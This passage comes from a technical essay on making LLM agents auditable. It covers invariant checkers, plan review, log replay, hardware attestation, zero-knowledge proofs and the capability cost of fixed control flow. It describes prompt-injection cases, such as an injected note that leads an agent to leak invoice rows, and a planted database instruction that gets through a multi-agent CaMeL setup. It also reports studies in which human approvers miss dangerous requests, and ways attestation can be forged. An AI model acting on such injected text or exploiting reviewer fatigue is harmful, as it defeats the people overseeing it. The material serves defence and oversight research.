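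The auditor can confirm the $25,000 limit in a minute by reading the loop body once. Each pass makes at most one payment, of less than $500, to an account on file. No pass reads anything that an earlier pass wrote, so this holds for all 50 passes, and she can check two cases instead of 2^50.

The invoices are separate only for rules about single payments. Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice and the firm wants a rule that no invoice is paid twice. The program now needs a memory:

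```
if inv.number not in paid and inv.payee in APPROVED and inv.amount < 500 then
    pay(account_on_file(inv.payee), inv.amount)
    add inv.number to paid
```

The result of the thirtieth pass now depends on the 29 before it. The auditor can still avoid tracing all 2^50 paths by finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every pass keeps true. In this case, the invariant is that `paid` contains the number of every invoice paid so far and that none has been paid twice. She checks that it holds before the loop, then that one pass preserves it.

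Some much smaller programs are harder to check. For example, a pricing program might apply 12 discounts in order, each triggered by the price that the earlier ones left. It has only 4,096 paths, but a particular combination might push the price below cost, and an auditor couldn't tell that by reading the discounts one at a time. A final line that rejects any price below cost would make the program easy to check. The fixed list for the invoice job has only one path, but it leaves the $500 rule to a model. The number of paths therefore matters less than whether an auditor can check each part of the program separately.

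A monitor can provide some of this assurance without fixed control flow. If it limits a reactive agent to 50 payments, each under $500, that agent can't spend $25,000 either. With the fixed program, the auditor can also see from the text that each payment is made after reading one file and goes to the payee named there. The reactive agent could pay Hale 50 times without opening an invoice. In both cases, the auditor also has to check what the tools do and who can edit the list of approved payees.

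### Checking actions against a policy

For a rule about single calls, the auditor can give the policy to a solver like Cedar's. She hardly needs one for the invoice program, because the payment tool appears on one line, directly under the test that the rule requires. Rules about the combined effect of several agents are harder to check. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget, where one requests $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each request is within the budget, but if both agents act at once, the system overspends by $5,000.

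Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, lets agents propose changes but not make them. Each agent sees only its own part of the records and may use a language model, tools or anything else to decide what to propose. A checker then takes the proposals one at a time:

```
candidate = apply(state, action, time)
for rule in invariants                      # always in the same order
    verdict = rule(candidate)
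    if verdict ≠ pass then
        log(action, time, verdict, rule)    # rejected, or sent to a person
        return
log(action, time, approved)
state = candidate
```

The checker, which Sterling calls a "meta-agent", is a fixed program with no language model. Its single loop runs once per rule. Unlike a filter on tool calls, it tests the records as they would be after the action. In the budget case, it accepts whichever request arrives first and rejects the other.

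The main theorem treats everything unpredictable as one long sequence, ω. This includes the models' answers, the tools' results, the time on the clock and the order in which agents act. If the starting state s₀ satisfies the invariants, then for every ω,

every state reachable from s₀ under ω satisfies the invariants

The proof is by induction, much like the check on `paid`. The first state satisfies the rules, only the checker can change the state, and it never commits a state that fails a rule. Since ω can contain any answer, the theorem covers models that hallucinate or obey an injected instruction. A second theorem shows that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, no other step adds any, and nothing alters an entry afterwards.

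The invariants come from an ontology, a human expert's structured description of a field's objects, processes and roles. A language model turns the description into lists of agents and rules. One of Sterling's cases is billing for drug tests under Arizona's Medicaid programme. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days, while one who has recently relapsed may have only one every seven days. Suppose a patient has a detailed test on March 23, a quick test detects opioids on March 26, and his doctor orders another detailed test that day. A billing agent that still has him in the 90-day group would treat the second detailed test as covered, but the relapse has just moved him to the seven-day limit. The checker can catch this because it reads the billing, laboratory and clinical records together.

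Like Cedar's solver, the theorem can't show that the rules are the right ones. Sterling suggests following a patient through every stage of care and looking for a forbidden change that no rule blocks. This takes an expert. A false entry in the records can also satisfy every rule. When the checker refers a case to a person, that person may override the invariants, and the extended theorems hold only if nobody overrides them. All other work stops while the person decides. Language models drafted about 90% of the formal appendix, and Sterling checked it by reading, but the central argument is short enough for a reader to follow unaided.

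The checker stops at the first rule a proposal breaks, so the log records only one violation even if the proposal breaks three rules. An auditor who counts violations from the log will undercount violations of the rules near the end of the list.

### Approving a plan before it runs

Some systems have a person approve the agent's whole plan. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) describe one such system, *Osprey*, which works in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Osprey writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, including which earlier outputs each step will use. If operators have turned on plan review, they can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

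*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes one job done with Osprey. A user asked it to find the widest and narrowest gaps that certain magnets had used over three days, then move each magnet through that range and back, at 30 points, while measuring the beam. Osprey planned the lookups, the calculation, the scan and the final plot. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. The faster preparation must not introduce mistakes, because any interruption to the beam at this accelerator usually means losing at least half an hour.

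The plan doesn't specify everything Osprey will do, however. One step uses a reactive agent, restricted to a few lookup functions, to find the right control channels among about 10,000. A model writes each script during the run, so the operator can't read the scripts when approving the plan. The accelerator's staff have therefore configured Osprey to require an operator's approval before anything writes to the control system, and an operator can read the script at that point. Osprey can also make a new plan after an error, so an auditor should ask whether the operator has to approve the new plan too.

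Neither account measures how often operators catch a bad plan, but other research on plan review is discouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for tasks such as paying a credit card bill, and the agent's plan was flawed in three of the six tasks. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group. Those who could edit made the plans slightly worse on average, mostly by damaging correct ones. The participants were paid online workers with no money of their own at stake. At least one flaw was also hard to notice without knowing how the software executes a plan, because the plan put two currency trades in one step and the software could carry out only one action per step.

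Professionals also review plans incompletely. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents show them. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Checking the result more carefully than the plan is sensible for code, which a developer can still reject, but it doesn't work for a payment. Felder and colleagues also built a display that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on each part. In a test with 16 developers, they felt more in control, but their reviews took longer.

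They also cite a study of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they had been given. When a reactive agent receives its plan as text, a reviewer who approves the plan is approving only what the agent is supposed to do. A better display can't change that, but fixed control flow can, because separate software executes the plan and the agent can't depart from it.

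A plan also needs one approval where a reactive agent may need dozens, and people get worse at approving as the number of requests grows. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each completed a coding session in which one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was introducing as the new default, blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. They evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject one because they have changed their minds or dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many errors they catch. Care in one kind of review also doesn't carry over to another. In the survey reported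 in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers' general code-review habits were unrelated to how often they approved an agent's actions without looking closely.

What reviewers see makes a difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use an example close to the invoice firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the totals only. An injected note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions on requests like this, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

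| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last step, which only reorganises those facts, may have had no effect, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

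In Hossain and colleagues' design, software has to reconstruct the history of report.csv while the agent runs. A fixed program's text already contains the route from the invoice rows to the email, so software could work out the combined effect beforehand and show it beside the plan. An attacker could not influence that statement if the program was complete before the agent read any outside data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the danger of such influence in ordinary approvals, citing Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

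A tidy plan can also mislead without an attacker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A new display helped them find errors faster, but it didn't make their final judgments noticeably more accurate, and it left them more confident when they missed an error. Summarising a plan has a similar risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an abstract plan is easier to take in because it leaves out detail, but the problem may be in that detail. The invoice program doesn't need a summary because it is five lines long, but a desktop agent's plan can have more branches than anyone would read.

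### Replaying a run

An auditor can repeat a run of any agent whose log holds every answer from a model or tool. Agentic Redux makes this especially easy, since she can rebuild every state from the starting state and the approved entries without calling a model.

Fixed control flow lets an auditor test whether a log is complete. If the folder held three invoices, the invoice program must have listed the folder once, read three files, called the quarantined model three times and made at most three payments. A log with only two model calls is missing an entry. When a reactive agent skips from one action to another, the auditor can't tell from the order of the steps whether somebody deleted an entry.

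Playing back a log doesn't show that the recorded answers are genuine. Suppose an employee changes a model's answer in the log from $4,900 to $490 to explain an improper payment. Playback will still produce a $490 payment. To catch the change, the auditor has to give the model the same page again and compare its answer with the logged one, which works only if the same input reliably gives the same output.

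Running a model again on the same input often gives a different output. Software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, though a provider can remove this variation by recording the random seed or by always taking the likeliest token. Rounding errors can still change the output. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

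The order in which a model's sums are computed depends on what other customers are doing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches, and the graphics processor divides the work according to the batch's size. With one request, it might split a sum of four numbers between two units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit already has enough work, so one unit computes the whole sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. The results differ in their last digits. If a smudged digit on an invoice looks equally like a 4 and a 5, this difference may be enough to change the model's reading from $480 to $580, and the invoice goes unpaid. After one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

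The model's forward pass has the same multiplications and additions for every text of a given length, but this doesn't determine how the additions are grouped. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs of one model then gave identical outputs, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. The developers of SGLang, an open-source server, reduced the loss to about 34%. The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing them cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text at normal speed, then verifying it and redoing what doesn't match only for requests that need repeatable answers.

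Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead keeps the batch the same size. It processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in a batch, filling any empty places with dummy requests. The oblivious invoice program uses blank pages in the same way, and in both cases the padding adds extra work. For a batch of 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the fixed-order routines and 32.6 with CoRun. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different chip, a new version of the software or a different number of processors per model.

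An auditor shouldn't assume that a setting labelled "deterministic" is deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if any two runs with the same model, configuration, prompt and random state produce scores for all possible next tokens that agree to the last bit at every position both runs reach. The paper tested the deterministic modes of two open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With a small Gemma model, all four failed in every category of test, and vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons that varied how the server divided up a long prompt.

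The paper's server, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching can't affect the scores, and a separate automatic proof for the arithmetic routines. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than SGLang's and than either server's ordinary mode. The definition requires only that answers be repeatable, so a model that misreads a smudge the same way every time satisfies it.

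The EU AI Act's logging duty covers a high-risk system's whole lifetime and is meant to help providers and users identify risks and monitor the system. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Lawmakers postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays a firm's bills would probably not count as high-risk. The duty doesn't require runs to be repeatable, so a log could comply without recording the random seed or the server's configuration.

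### Confirming that the approved program ran

The auditor can identify a program by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the hash in the log matches the hash of the program she approved, the logged program is the one she approved. But the firm wrote the log, and it could have entered the approved hash while running a different program.

With attestation, the auditor relies on a chip maker instead of the firm to show which program was loaded. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with her own. The program usually runs at close to its normal speed.

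An auditor learns more from the hash when the hashed code determines more of the system's behavior. For the invoice program, she can confirm that the $500 test and the single payment line were in place. For a reactive agent, she can confirm that the approved loop, model and tools were in place, but these allow almost any sequence of actions. An agent that compiles a new program for each request falls in between. The hash taken at loading covers the compiler and the software that runs the programs, but not the programs, which don't exist yet. The attested software must therefore hash each new program and block any that nobody has approved.

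Attestation also can't show that nothing else ran. The firm could run the approved program in the protected area and a different one on another machine. To prevent this, the bank could accept only payments signed with a key that never leaves the protected area.

In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract signing keys from recent Intel processors. An attacker could use those keys to forge attestations. Protected areas also leave memory addresses visible, and Jo and colleagues used these addresses to recover prompts from a confidential virtual machine. A firm that runs the auditor's program over private data on a rented machine therefore has a reason to want the identical trace, the strictest grade of fixed control flow.

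A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the hardware. The firm publishes a commitment to its model, which is like a hash of the weights. For each answer, the firm can prove that the committed model gives this output on this input, without revealing the weights. The auditor can check the proof with far less work than the firm needed to produce it.

To make such a proof, the firm first writes the computation as a list of equations over whole numbers, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The equations have to be the same for every input, so there is no way to write a jump. Programmers remove branches as cryptographers do, by computing both arms and selecting one with a number c. The equation c × (1 − c) = 0 forces c to be 0 or 1. A comparison takes more work. To show that an invoice is under $500, the firm writes 49,999 minus the amount in cents as a sum of 16 binary digits:

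49,999 − amount = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + ... + 32,768b₁₅, where each bᵢ × (1 − bᵢ) = 0

If the amount were $500 or more, the left side would be negative. Modulo a large prime, a small negative number becomes a very large positive one, which doesn't fit in 16 digits, so no solution exists. A similar set of digits has to show that the amount is within a sensible range. One comparison in an ordinary program therefore becomes more than 30 equations.

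Proofs therefore work best for computations whose steps are already fixed, and a dense transformer's forward pass is close to the required form. Its matrix multiplications translate directly, while softmax, `relu` and rounding need extra equations or lookup tables. Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions doesn't change the result, but the proof covers what customers received only if the firm served them the whole-number version of its model. For programs with many branches, some systems instead prove each step of a general-purpose processor. These systems can handle any program, but each step takes much more work to prove.

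Even with fixed control flow, generating a proof takes far too long for routine use with large models. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes on a graphics processor to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself takes about a second or less. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. Later systems are faster for small models, but generating a proof still takes far longer than the computation it covers.

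An auditor can reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a few answers, provided that the firm has committed to all of them before it learns which ones she will choose. Suppose the firm secretly used a different model for 5% of its invoices. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance that she catches at least one substitution is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

At 15 minutes each, 60 proofs take 15 hours. If the firm gives the auditor the weights and uses a deterministic server, she can rerun the same 60 invoices in a few minutes and compare the answers directly.

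## The measured cost in capability

Fixing an agent's steps in advance makes the agent easier to check, but it can no longer choose its next step based on earlier results. This restriction doesn't reduce performance on some tasks, but it makes others impossible.

### What an agent gains by looking

Suppose a firm keeps 1,024 versions of its payment software. A bug first appeared in one version and has remained in every version since, and the developers want to find where it started. If they can use earlier results to choose each test, they start in the middle, with version 512. If that version has the bug, the first faulty version is between 1 and 512; otherwise, it is between 513 and 1,024. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough.

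If the developers have to choose every test beforehand, they need 1,023, one for each version except the last. If they skipped version 700, they couldn't tell whether the bug first appeared in 700 or 701. Checking the results once partway through reduces the total to 62. They can test every 32nd version first (31 tests) to find which block of 32 contains the change, then test the other 31 versions in that block.

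| When the developers see results | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1,023 |
| Once along the way | 62 |
| Four times along the way | 15 |
| After every test | 10 |

The gap also depends on the tools. If a tool could report any binary digit of the faulty version's number, ten questions chosen beforehand would be enough to identify it. Similarly, an agent browsing a shop's catalogue has to look at every page unless it has a search function that returns every match.

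An agent can commit to its steps and still look, as long as it has prepared for what it might see. The ten-test search is itself a fixed program:

```
low = 1, high = 1024
repeat 10 times
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if has_bug(mid) then high = mid
    else low = mid + 1
```

Researchers in AI planning studied this difference long before language models. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) describes classical planning as assuming that the planner can fully observe the state of the world and knows the possible states in advance. Conformant planning drops that assumption and looks for one list of actions that works in every possible state. For example, a robot that doesn't know where it is in a ten-metre corridor can reach the left-hand wall by driving left for ten metres. Contingent planning prepares a branch for each thing the robot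 might observe. In the terms of the earlier table, a conformant plan is a fixed list and a contingent plan is a fixed program.

A contingent plan can handle only the problems its author anticipated. Suppose version 512 won't start because a library it needs no longer exists. `has_bug` then returns an error, and the program above stops. A developer or a reactive agent would try version 511, but the program needs a fallback written in advance.

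### Hand-built workflows against reactive agents

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared the two approaches on 19 benchmarks in areas such as finance, mathematics, planning and health. Each coauthor spent about six weeks building and tuning agents for one to three benchmarks. For each benchmark, they wrote a static workflow in Python and then gave the same tools to a reactive agent. Some of the tools were model calls that received only part of the text. For comparison, they also tested a single model call with no tools.

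| Benchmark | Static workflow | Reactive agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Tax rules (RuleArena) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Customer service (τ-bench Retail) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
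| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The static workflow scored higher on 12 benchmarks and the reactive agent on seven, and the workflow cost less on all 19. But the benchmarks on financial reports and tax rules account for more than half of the total difference in scores. Without them, the average is 0.64 for the workflow and 0.60 for the agent.

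The comparison also favours the workflows because they were tuned by hand, while the reactive agent ran on a default prompt and its tool calls often failed because of errors that tuning might have fixed. In Kumar and colleagues' results, hand-written prompts raised the average for a single call from 0.47 to 0.56, a slightly bigger gain than the workflows' lead over the reactive agent. All the results in the table come from DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have long since overtaken.

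In τ-bench Retail, an agent helps a simulated customer with orders. A reactive agent should do well there because the customer's wishes emerge during the conversation. It scored four points more than the workflow, but cost $7.03 per 100 cases instead of $4.75. The reactive agent also led on six other benchmarks, which are mostly short puzzles and calculations. On the penguin questions, a single model call beat both kinds of agent, and a task that a model can solve in one call can't show how much an agent gains by seeing the result of one step before choosing the next.

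Kumar and colleagues also had a strong coding model write or improve the workflows. On eight of the benchmarks, the best of these learned workflows averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built ones. Part of the gain came from an unintended shortcut on three tasks that turned out not to need a language model. For these, the coding model wrote Python programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that used text patterns to extract the facts and then searched for a solution. The programs never called the tools the designers had provided. On a meeting-planning benchmark, the score rose from 0.37 to 1.00 and the cost of model calls fell to zero.

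Most of the shortcut programs also worked on new problems from the same benchmark, but a text pattern that fits the benchmark's phrasing may fail on a request worded differently. An auditor can replay such a program exactly, since it makes no model calls, but she has to read hundreds of steps of generated code instead of a short workflow built from tools she has already checked. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing learned workflows to later research. On three reasoning tasks where they saw no shortcuts, most of the learned workflows still beat the hand-built ones.

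### Desktop tasks planned before the agent sees the screen

Desktop agents are a harder test, because a user's request rarely describes the state of the computer. To find next month's weather forecast, an agent needs to know whether a browser is open and what page it is on. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built CaMeL-NOVA, whose planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen. The program follows a routine of observing, verifying and acting:

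```
view = describe_screen("which program is open?")
if verify(view, "a web browser is open") then
    click(find("address bar"))
else
    click(find("browser icon on the desktop"))
```

Quarantined models carry out `describe_screen`, `verify` and `find` during the run. Because almost any step can go wrong, the planner has to prepare many fallbacks.

| Average plan | AgentDojo tasks | Desktop, without the routine | Desktop, with the routine |
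|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

About half of the steps in a desktop plan are fallbacks that don't run, but they are still worth having. On a set of 60 tasks, plans with the fallback routine succeeded on 35 within three attempts, compared with 11 for plans without it. However, an auditor has four times as much code to read as for an AgentDojo task, and a hostile page can try to steer the agent into any of the extra branches.

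Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary reactive agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. It solved 109 of the 339 tasks that have an automatic check. CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude reading the screen, then had five attempts at each of those 109 tasks. It solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. With 20 attempts, the share rose to about 73%.

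The 28% is closer to what a user would experience. Counting the best of five attempts (pass@5) assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt and that the others did no harm. Those assumptions are reasonable for finding a web page but not for sending an email. The reactive agent was also handicapped by having only 15 steps. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, including 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default, while its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

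The test was unfair to CaMeL-NOVA in another respect. Foerster and colleagues chose the 109 tasks because the reactive agent had just solved them, so CaMeL-NOVA had to match any successes that were due to luck. The reactive agent would probably have failed some of them on a second run. The test also excluded tasks that only CaMeL-NOVA could solve.

The paper also reports a relative gain of up to 19% for small models. UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA, but the second score allows three attempts instead of one. Among the 339 tasks with an automatic check, UI-TARS solved 60 alone, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. CaMeL-NOVA also used a separate, far larger model to write its plans.

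The planner affects success more than the model that reads the screen does. On one set of 60 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA's success rate within five attempts varied by only 3.3 percentage points across three very different screen-reading models. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, the most of nine planners, while weaker planners left out fallbacks. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect the loss in capability to shrink as planning models improve. Planning everything at once also limits computation. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 29.6 times for a version based on FIDES, which calls its planner again at every step.

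### How many web tasks need replanning

Piet and colleagues classified website tasks instead of running an agent on them. Six annotators went through 860 WebArena tasks and judged whether someone could write a program for each one in advance, using only the request and a description of the site's operations. They concluded that none of the tasks needs a new plan while the program runs, that 699 (81%) need no language model during the run, and that the other 161 (19%) need one only to process data. For example, a program looking for the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots needs a language model to read the listings, because sellers describe the slots in different ways.

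These figures apply only if every site offers a complete, trustworthy interface, and many do not. The forum's interface covers only a third of its tasks, and even on GitLab some functions exist only as buttons on a page.

The classification also shows only that a suitable program exists, not that a model would write it. Baya, which had nearly complete interfaces, still failed on more than a fifth of its WebArena tasks, though the reactive agents failed on more.

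*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) compares web agents that plan once with agents that make a new plan at every step. It tests them on 158 WebArena tasks that five models without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts. Both kinds of agent read each page before choosing each click, so neither has a fixed program. The table shows how many of the tasks each agent solved at least once in five runs, and how often it succeeded on the tasks it could solve.

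| Model | New plan at every step | One plan at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% of tasks, 39% of runs | 5.7% of tasks, 53% of runs |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 5.1% of tasks, 55% of runs | 2.5% of tasks, 85% of runs |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% of tasks, 42% of runs | 5.1% of tasks, 42% of runs |

For Gemini and Qwen, replanning made it possible to solve more tasks but made success less consistent. Zambrano and colleagues found that agents that kept replanning often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or declared a step finished too early. The percentages represent only 4 to 15 tasks, so a few lucky runs could change the order. A single initial plan often did better when it was written as a short narrative or a checklist instead of a numbered list.

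Shahnovsky and Dror's comparison deserves less weight. They report overall success rates of 38.4% for an agent that works step by step and 36.3% for one that plans first. But the rates they report for individual sites are all between 2.5% and 13%, so the overall figures can't be averages of them. Their planning agent also reads every page before it acts.

### What well-specified benchmarks leave out

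Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that suit a fixed plan. To score an agent automatically, the designers need to know the right outcome in advance, and the easiest way to ensure this is to spell it out in the request. Real users often leave more open. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests into three levels by how much they leave to outside data:

- The request gives the action and all its details, as in changing the user's address to one that he has typed.
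- The request gives the action but not every detail, as in paying the bill in a certain file.
- The request leaves the action itself to the data, as in carrying out everything on a to-do list.

A fixed program can handle the first two levels. *Trident* (2026) reports that only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that most tasks in the most widely used benchmarks take only one to three steps.

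Newer benchmarks include more open-ended requests. In the benchmark from *Trident*, at least part of the plan depends on content that the agent has to read in 43 of 45 tasks. *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks, which average 7.1 steps and all require the agent to adapt its plan and follow helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. Some filters that scan text for injections did even worse, because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones and blocked nearly everything.

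*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly generated test cases. CaMeL allowed 2.5% of attacks, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injected instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks.

These tests show that input-independent control flow can greatly reduce an agent's capability, but not how often users would experience that loss. Researchers designed several of the tests to expose weaknesses in existing defences, and *Trident* also presents its own defence. A benchmark of open requests overstates the loss for a firm whose agent does the same well-defined job every day, and AgentDojo understates it for a personal assistant.

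### Fixed pipelines for fixing software

Software engineering has a longer record. In 2024, a system called Agentless replaced the reactive loop with a pipeline that finds the faulty code, writes a repair and checks it, always in that order. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 194 and SWE-agent, a reactive agent, solved 116, so at that time a fixed pipeline evidently helped more than letting the model choose what to examine next.

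Reactive agents have since far exceeded that score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 410 of the problems with mini-SWE-agent, a simple reactive loop that leaves nearly every decision to the model. But the model and the scaffold both changed, so the difference doesn't show how Agentless would do with a current model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes this as a general problem with comparisons of coding agents. It also cites evidence that overly detailed problem descriptions inflate scores. Such descriptions would particularly help a fixed pipeline, which has fewer chances to find missing information.

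More recent comparisons mostly set one reactive scaffold against another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three such scaffolds on 642 tasks:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models. All three scaffolds let the model run code, read the result and try again, so we can't infer that the stronger models could do without this loop.

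The loop isn't always an advantage. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model trained as a coding agent on the simpler job of writing a single function. The version with 32 billion weights scored 66.6 when it answered directly, 39.6 in a reactive scaffold limited to ten steps, and 63.5 when the limit was 75. The version with 7 billion weights scored 5.9 directly and 24.5 in the scaffold. A tight limit can make a reactive agent look much worse than it is, which is a reason for caution about the 15-step limit in Foerster and colleagues' experiment.

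Some designs fix the stages but leave choices within them. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes RepairAgent, which restricts the tools available at each stage of a repair. An auditor can check which tools the agent could use at each stage but can't predict how it will use them.

For narrow jobs, a fixed pipeline can still beat general coding agents. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that turns business process diagrams into working agents. The researchers compared it with two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, on ten processes. The pipeline's agents scored about 9 to 20 percentage points higher at making exactly the right tool calls, and the token cost of generating them was over 95% lower. However, the researchers drew up the ten processes themselves, and every process had a single correct path for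 any given input.

The pipeline produces agents that are themselves reactive, although Borman and colleagues could have run the processes as fixed graphs. They preferred reactive agents because a customer may correct a detail or change an earlier decision halfway through a conversation. These conversations vary, unlike the job of building the agents, which stays the same from one process to the next.

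### What firms deploy

Firms seem to find fixed workflows sufficient for a good deal of useful work. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, 16 of which relied on structured workflows. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing the medical need and identifying risks, always in that order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automatic checks on the results. In a separate survey of deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

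The teams accepted less capability mainly to gain reliability. Security was a lesser reason, and several teams regarded it as a by-product of measures such as read-only access. Their workflows also don't set every step in advance. The insurance agent decides how to carry out each of its three stages, so by the earlier definition it may still be reactive within them.

Firms may not have deployed agents in jobs for which a fixed workflow would be too limiting, so we can learn little about those jobs from this evidence. Pan and colleagues also recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they collected the data between April and November 2025. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so firms may now let agents run for longer.

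### Agents that delegate to other agents

In large tasks, one agent often assigns work to several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses it. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, and an orchestrator sends a message containing the summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents never show the planted text to their planners, but the notification agent's planner treats the orchestrator's whole message, including the summary, as a trusted request and adds the email to its program.

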